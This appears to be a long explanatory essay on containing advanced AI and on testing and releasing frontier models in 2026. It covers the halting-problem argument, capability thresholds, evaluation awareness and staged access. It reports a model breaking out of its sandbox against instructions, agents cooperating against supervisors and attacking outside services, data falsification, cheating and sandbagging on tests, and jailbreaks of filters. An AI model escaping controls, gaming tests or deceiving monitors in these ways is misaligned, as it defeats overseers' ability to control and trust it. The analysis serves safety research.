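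The games prove little. A player who could persuade only one gatekeeper in four would still win twice in a row one time in 16, and Yudkowsky later lost two of three further games played for larger sums. The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what happened. The conditions were also unrealistic. A real gatekeeper could think about a request overnight and consult other people, as a commenter points out on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by someone who played the AI and lost.

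On the other hand, a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than the person playing the AI. The games cast doubt on the idea that no sensible person would open the box, but they can't show how often a well-run team would open it.

### The halting problem

There is also an argument that containment is impossible in principle, however careful the guards are. It is based on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

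Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 without a stopping rule. Many programs are much harder to predict. One might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop only if it finds one. Running it may not show whether it ever stops, because a program that is still going after a year could stop the next day.

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program would stop on any given input.

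Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure existed, called Halt. A programmer could use it to build another program, called Contrary, which takes the code of any program as its input. Contrary uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own code. If it would, Contrary runs forever, and otherwise Contrary stops.

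The programmer then gives Contrary its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong in both cases, so a perfect version of Halt can't exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use Turing's result to prove something similar about harm. They imagine a procedure called Harm, which always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. A second procedure, Control, would use the answer to block harmful programs and allow all the others. The proof shows that Harm can't exist:

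1. Take any program, T, and any input, I. Suppose somebody wants to know whether T stops when it runs on I.
2. Write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that definitely harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
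5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so a perfect Harm is impossible too.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this general result about programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with inputs as complex as the state of the world, and could take at least one harmful action. Predicting whether such a machine would do harm would then require predicting what arbitrary programs do. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem in every case.

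*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential risk research center CSER, traces the core of this argument to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 Rice showed that no general procedure can tell whether a program's behavior has a particular property, if some programs have the property and others don't. This applies to all programs, not just AI, and to harmless properties too, such as whether a program correctly identifies prime numbers.

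### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy would stop it whenever there was reason to predict harm, and let it act the rest of the time. They show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm. Containment in the ordinary sense means limiting what a system can reach, which doesn't require such a procedure.

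A checker can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose it allows a program to run only if it finds a proof within an hour that the program is harmless. It would refuse many harmless programs, but it would never allow a harmful one if its definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out such a checker. They accept that practical methods could make the error rate very small, though not zero, and a cautious checker can be designed so that all its errors are refusals.

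Defining harm may be a bigger obstacle than the halting problem. The proof assumes that someone could write a reliable set of control strategies in a programming language, but nobody knows how to specify "harms people" precisely enough. People also can't yet prove much about the behavior of a neural network with a trillion weights, so a checker that required such proofs today might reject every useful model.

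CSER's main objection is that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Another option is to restrict what developers build. They could start with components proved safe in some respect and combine them only in ways proved to preserve that property. Every system they built would then have it.

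CSER adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that even a system better than people at all their routine tasks wouldn't need to run them. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification, or proving mathematically that software does what it should, works only for very restricted programs, such as some used in train scheduling. They doubt that a system with such restrictions could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgment that they haven't proved.

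The busy beaver, an example that Alfonseca and colleagues use, shows how hard prediction can be even when it is possible. Among simple machines with the same number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper, nobody knew whether this machine was the busy beaver, because it was unclear whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it was, so the halting problem did not prevent people from settling this case, but doing so took 35 years even for machines with five states.

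Physical isolation removes the need to predict what an AI will do. The proof itself depends on isolation, because T can safely run in step 2 only if isolation prevents it from hurting anyone. Likewise, an AI on a perfectly sealed computer could not carry out the harmful action at the end of HaltHarm, even if it tried. Physics and engineering determine whether anyone can build such a seal.

Web browsers use an imperfect version of this approach. They run programs from unfamiliar websites without determining whether each one is harmful, and instead limit what the programs can reach. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people reasonably rely on software without formal guarantees, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER also accepts that the consequences of running a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice.

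### Isolation and usefulness

A more serious objection to containment than the one from computability is that whatever lets a superintelligence's benefits out could let harm out too. A perfectly sealed superintelligence would be safe but worthless, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on one will want something from it. Anything it provides has to affect the world through people or machines.

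The risk of using a boxed AI's output depends on whether people can check it without trusting the AI. A small program can verify a formal mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, so a boxed AI could do valuable mathematics at fairly low risk. New medicines are harder to check, because trials may miss effects that take years to appear. Software can contain a deliberate flaw that reviewers miss among a million lines of code. People may not find out whether advice on military strategy or economic policy was good until they have acted on it.

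People will most want a superintelligence for problems they can't solve themselves, and its answers to many of those will be especially hard to check. Stronger containment doesn't make them easier to check. *Superintelligence 13* mentions AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for a cryptographic box, in which an AI would run in encrypted form on a computer that could not decode the data it processed. Only someone with the key could read the results. Such a box could be very hard to escape, but its owner would still have to decrypt an answer and decide whether to act on it.

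Human checking also becomes impractical as companies use AI for more work. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each one asks permission for a single action every hour. If a person needs a minute to review each request, the company needs about 167 people reviewing requests without a break:

10,000 minutes of review per hour ÷ 60 ≈ 167 people

In practice, companies use other AI systems for most of this checking. The containment is only as good as those systems, and if they are as capable as the agents they watch, the company has to worry about their alignment too.

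### Which assumptions the 2026 incidents test

If a barrier fails to contain a current model, it would probably also fail against a much more capable one that tried to get past it. But a barrier's success against current models is little evidence that it would contain a superintelligence.

Chalmers warned that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape a virtual world if it wanted to. The OpenAI incident suggests that an AI doesn't need a general desire for freedom to try to escape, since the agents looked for ways out because they were trying to get passing scores on a test. The incident also supports Lampson's doubt that anyone can identify every channel in a complex system, because the people responsible for the software didn't know about some of the flaws the agents used. It also counts against the assumption that developers would quickly notice an escape and shut the system down.

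Every sandbox in these incidents had some connection to the outside, whether or not the developer knew about it, so the incidents don't show that an AI could overcome strict physical isolation. They also provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people. No incident could confirm or refute the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which is about what is possible for all programs.

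### Containment, alignment, both or neither

Mustafa Suleyman wants containment to come before alignment. That order makes sense for testing, when a developer can isolate a system and study a small part of its output. It makes less sense as a permanent arrangement for a superintelligence that people use every day, because each new use weakens the isolation. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down AI research, since they give people time to find a better solution. It also suggests that a well-controlled AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation.

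The case for putting alignment first is that a useful superintelligence will influence the world from inside almost any box, so its goals matter most. Pachocki argues that future systems must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. But nobody can yet confirm that a system has such values, and developers need containment while they try to find out.

Researchers have also long disagreed about whether good behavior will last as models improve. Geoffrey Irving told Reed he had discussed this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving, who expects a significant change once models surpass people, is less confident of this.

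Irving describes the largest companies as combining alignment and containment. They train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor them closely. The combination is stronger than either alone, because alignment should reduce the number of escape attempts and containment should limit the damage from the rest. However, monitoring may be getting harder just as developers need it more. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because the models are getting better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down.

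AI supervisors might help people control a system more capable than themselves. Irving compares the problem to Lyndon Johnson's time as majority leader of the US Senate. Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Similarly, one superintelligence might expose another's tricks to people who would have missed them. This would work only if the two didn't cooperate against the people supervising them, and OpenAI's agents cooperated readily in July.

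Companies could take stronger precautions more easily if they slowed down. Irving suggests that during a temporary pause, developers could use safer methods that run perhaps two to ten times slower. Strict isolation might justify a similar slowdown. But a forum post, *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online*, points out that even a perfect box would contain only one system, and another developer could still build an unsafe one.

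Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody should build a superintelligence. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem*, a response to an article that the book was meant to expand on, argues that an AI that kept improving itself would become wise instead of pursuing human extinction. Chalmers had considered a similar possibility, based on Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral, but he leaned toward David Hume's view that a very intelligent being could have almost any values. If Hume was right, greater intelligence would make a system harder to contain but no better behaved.

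Opponents of building superintelligence can argue that a mistake might kill everyone, that developers should therefore have strong evidence that their precautions will work before they begin, and that no developer has that evidence now. This argument doesn't require proof that containment is impossible.

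## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Strong precautions are expensive, so developers mostly reserve them for models that have crossed a capability threshold. Testing directly whether a model has crossed one would often mean letting it do something harmful, such as coaching a novice to make a weapon. Testers instead give the model safer tasks that need similar skills and judge from the results how dangerous it has become.

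### How an assessment works

Testers first try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Scores depend on the instructions, tools and time a model gets. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model's scores as a lower bound on its ability, because further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out more.

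Refusals can also hide ability, since a model that declines to answer a question about viruses may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore either tests a version that doesn't refuse or counts each refusal as a correct answer. How it counted refusals affected one of the four tests it uses for its High biology threshold, which covers help for novices.

| What the test covers | OpenAI's warning line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
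|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI based these lines on how human experts performed. On three of the tests, a model has to do about as well as the top fifth of those experts. Astra passed three of the four lines, or two if refusals count as wrong answers. OpenAI treats it as High, which the company calls a precaution. All four tests consist of written questions, and studies of people working in real laboratories may change the conclusion.

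Developers also need a margin between the test result and the threshold, because abilities keep growing after the test. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's attempt to measure this growth by the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that leading models can reliably complete. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. At the faster rate it grows about 2.4-fold in half a year:

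2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

If a model is just below a threshold in January, its successor could be well above it by July. The same model can also improve between tests. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. That difference could be chance, because two versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. Anthropic gave up its fixed sixfold buffer because nobody could say how large a buffer should be, so the size is now largely a matter of judgment.

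Experts then have to decide what the scores mean and whether the test measured what it was supposed to. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out working designs without knowing how many there were. OpenAI read transcripts and found that some interim versions had inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test software. AISI has found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Scores can therefore overstate what a model can do as well as understate it.

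### When nobody can rule it out

A model near a threshold will often pass some tests and fail others. Developers now often treat such a model as having crossed, because one kind of mistake would be much worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when:

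*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If missing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, then treating a model as dangerous does less expected harm whenever the probability that it has crossed the threshold is above 1%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is probably large for weapons that could kill thousands of people. Waiting until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

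If testing fails to detect a dangerous model, criminals may use it before its developer has added the right safeguards. A false alarm delays research and keeps useful abilities from people who need them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security teams were already facing high refusal rates. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work that had little to do with security. Those interruptions also reduce safety if they cause defenders to find fewer flaws.

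Requiring safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold gives the company a better reason to test thoroughly. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a company could avoid them by testing badly and finding nothing. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, bad testing leaves more doubt, which triggers the safeguards. This works only if the company is honest about its doubts. The rule also becomes less informative as models improve, because once it applies to every new model, it no longer helps identify the more dangerous ones.

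### OpenAI's assessment of Astra

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of promising results in coding and hacking tests, and published it the next day. Based on preliminary scores and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. That was enough to bring in stricter controls while testing continued, but it was not a finding that Astra had crossed the threshold. Three days later, Axios nevertheless wrote that the model had "reached critical hacking abilities".

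OpenAI retired two older tests as saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish one model from another. One of the harder tests that replaced them was ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. So the company built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

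Differences in scoring may explain some of the drop. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and combines the results of five attempts, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. Astra's 39% on flaws it could not have memorized is still better evidence of skill than its 100% on flaws it might have memorized. Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

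Other tests showed a large improvement over the previous model. OpenAI ran the first two in the table below. Irregular, the testing company involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Analyze 262 program files without their source code, in up to four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
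| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks from start to finish | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI's own specialists ran the tests closest to the wording of the threshold. They gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack. The specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user's account to full control.

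On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had judged to meet the Critical threshold. The published evidence was strong but did not quite match the definition, which requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, whereas OpenAI described two. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of its Easy challenges and 39% of its Hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the Elite category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's decision was still reasonable, because failing to recognize that a model had crossed the threshold would have been much worse than a false alarm.

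The UK's AISI provided stronger support in December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without help. AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route for the model to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the new range with a security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

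GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the network was not easy for every modern model.

Constantin adds that AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. The results are relevant mainly to the second way to meet the definition, which is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, especially ones with people defending them. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error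 had given the models more initial access than AISI intended.

### Anthropic's biology judgment on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold for known weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment but doubted that threshold tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

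Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. A working attack on a browser proves that Astra can produce one. But if a model fails a biology task, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or chosen the wrong task. They also cannot settle the question by asking the model to design a new weapon and then testing it.

OpenAI tests for its Critical biology threshold indirectly, using four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how small changes to a human protein affect what it does. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, below the warning line of 0.60. It also fell short on the other three, and on one it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI calls its lines preliminary, and three of them rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the lines are too high, a model could become dangerous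 without reaching them.

The hacking results give some support to Mowshowitz's doubt. On Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's models went from 1 success in 22 to 10 in 22 in one generation, and a company that had tested only the earlier model would have had little warning of the jump. A low score is also inconclusive because a model might do badly on purpose without its monitors noticing, as Astra could when testers told it to.

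### What testing before release can miss

Capability tests don't show how a model will behave in ordinary work over hours or days, so it can cause trouble even with abilities its developer already knew about.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it, the model did things that none of the company's pre-release tests had revealed.

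In one case the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

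Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier like this. OpenAI's existing tests suited shorter tasks, and a test that ended after half an hour would have recorded this model as staying in its sandbox. Checking actions one at a time also worked poorly, because in some tasks each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence produced a result OpenAI would not have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause the task. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor and then restored limited access.

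These replays are useful, but they mostly test for failures that have already happened. OpenAI reported seeing no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It published this on 20 July 2026, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own hacking tests, which lacked this kind of monitoring. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do, so a company also has to watch the model in use and be ready to stop it.

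### Evaluation awareness

Longer and more varied tests help less if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, 500 tests would include only about 20 in which the model didn't raise the possibility, and it might suspect a test in some of those 20 without writing down its suspicion.

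This figure includes cases where the model only considered that it might be in a test, so it isn't comparable with the 43% from Anthropic's own tests, which counted only records where awareness seemed to affect a significant choice. Awareness would do no harm if the model behaved the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks its models for this consistency but has not measured it in Mythos 5.2.

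Apollo Research had already run into this problem with a Claude model, and it did so again when it tested Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

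*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence, even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. The researchers studied why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. In simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for believing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

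Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on this incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. Both would produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

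One way to reduce the problem is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one, while another AI simulated the computer system's responses. Monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI left out every case where either model showed signs of suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than Apollo's low rates, though it covers only routine coding inside one company and can't rule out that the models had suspicions they didn't express.

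### Recognizing a weak assessment

An outsider can't repeat most of these tests but can often tell whether a company has tested seriously. One warning sign is a saturated test, on which every recent model scores close to the maximum. Another high score then shows only that the new model has kept the basic skill. OpenAI says in its report that two of its four High biology tests may be saturated, so readers can discount those results. It is considering retiring both tests.

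Low scores are hard to trust when a company says little about how it obtained them. A good report states which version of the model the testers used, whether it refused any tasks, what tools it had, and how many attempts and how much time it got. The time limit alone can reverse a result. GPT-6 Astra needed more than 40 hours in most of its successful runs on AISI's network, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded mostly failures and might have concluded that the network was safe.

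Another bad sign is that nobody outside the company has tested the claim. OpenAI tempted Astra to attack two services outside its assigned task, and Astra never did. AISI then tried a different temptation, simulating difficult hacking tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra took such actions more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's tests, although it had behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests.

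Both sets of results can be correct, because they come from different situations. OpenAI had warned that its clean result covered only two planted services, and AISI's simulations may have looked artificial to the model. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would not have known that a small change of setting could produce an attack in about one run in eight. The length of an outside test also matters, because a few days may be enough to find a serious problem but are rarely enough to rule one out.

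## Deciding on release and widening access in stages

Tests roughly show what a model can do, and safeguards determine how much of that ability each user can reach. A developer has to consider both when deciding whether to give a particular group access, because a model may be too dangerous for the public but very useful to a company that maintains an operating system. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this decision in 2026 with models that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to everyone in September.

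### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a step the company had never taken before. Internal use began on 24 February, and staff found that the model could independently discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

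Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the skills that help defenders repair software would also help attackers break into it. It published its reasons on 7 April in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It also rated the overall catastrophic risk as low and described the model as its best-aligned by essentially every available measure.

According to a footnote, this decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic's main safety policy played no part in its most cautious release decision, but defenders can reply that the company acted on a danger its rules had missed.

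Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model through its Project Glasswing program, on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

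Choosing these partners made sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects many people who never use the model. It also meant that a private company decided who could defend themselves first. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, got access early, while most governments, hospitals and small security firms had to wait.

### How dangerous outsiders thought it was

The first independent tests supported Anthropic's view that something had changed. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the institute's estimated trend, in which hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months.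 The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

By May, many security professionals were less alarmed. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some of them considered the wider reaction overblown. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), outside tests suggested that a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. Early users of both companies' models found that people still had to direct the work and check the results. Wiblin had earlier presented an explainer video that some viewers found too alarming. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered "50/50".

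Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought the public evidence together in June. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a large and real improvement in turning known flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The improvement in finding flaws was much less clear. Glasswing partners reported many more flaws than usual, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. At the partners' price of $125 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), $100 million would buy up to 800 billion tokens:

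$100,000,000 ÷ $125 × 1,000,000 = 800,000,000,000

A weaker model with that budget would probably have found a lot of flaws too.

The evidence supports temporarily restricting access more than it supports the early panic. If Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, withholding it could give defenders a few months to repair their software, but not much more. The benefit depended on how many repairs defenders finished before other companies caught up.

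Some people thought even a temporary restriction was a mistake. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that keeping a model for internal use was risky because a company learns much more about a model from releasing it. He suggested that Anthropic release a version that refused too many hacking requests or passed them to a weaker model, and Anthropic did something very similar two months later.

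### Fable 5 and its filters

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, for existing Glasswing partners. Anthropic's system card describes them as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview in most areas, so the public was not getting a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

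Fable 5 depends on classifiers that check users' requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. An answer from a slightly weaker model is less annoying than a refusal, so Anthropic could set the classifiers very cautiously.

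Anthropic was especially cautious about biology. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, but Anthropic was no longer sure that was enough and sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. It also began keeping records of all use of these models, including by business customers, for 30 days. A single request in an attack may look innocent, so investigators need the earlier requests to recognize the pattern.

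Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner tried harmful hacking requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That weakens the 1,000-hour result, because the testers' skill matters more than the total hours they spend.

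These safeguards were designed mainly to stop malicious customers. Anthropic's alignment tests found little misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, about as much as in Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 later attacked real organizations during hacking tests. A filter on users' requests offers little protection when a user asks for something legitimate and the model does it in a harmful way.

### The June suspension and version 5.2

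Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

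Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its later tests support the objection, since every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

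The dispute was partly about what a jailbreak had unlocked. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so a jailbreak may get past a classifier and unlock only ordinary security work. Anthropic said this was true of the Amazon method, and government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. The company still added a classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts routine programming more often. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

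Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could help companies decide in advance how serious a jailbreak must be for them to restrict access. The draft does not yet set that threshold, although Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe cases.

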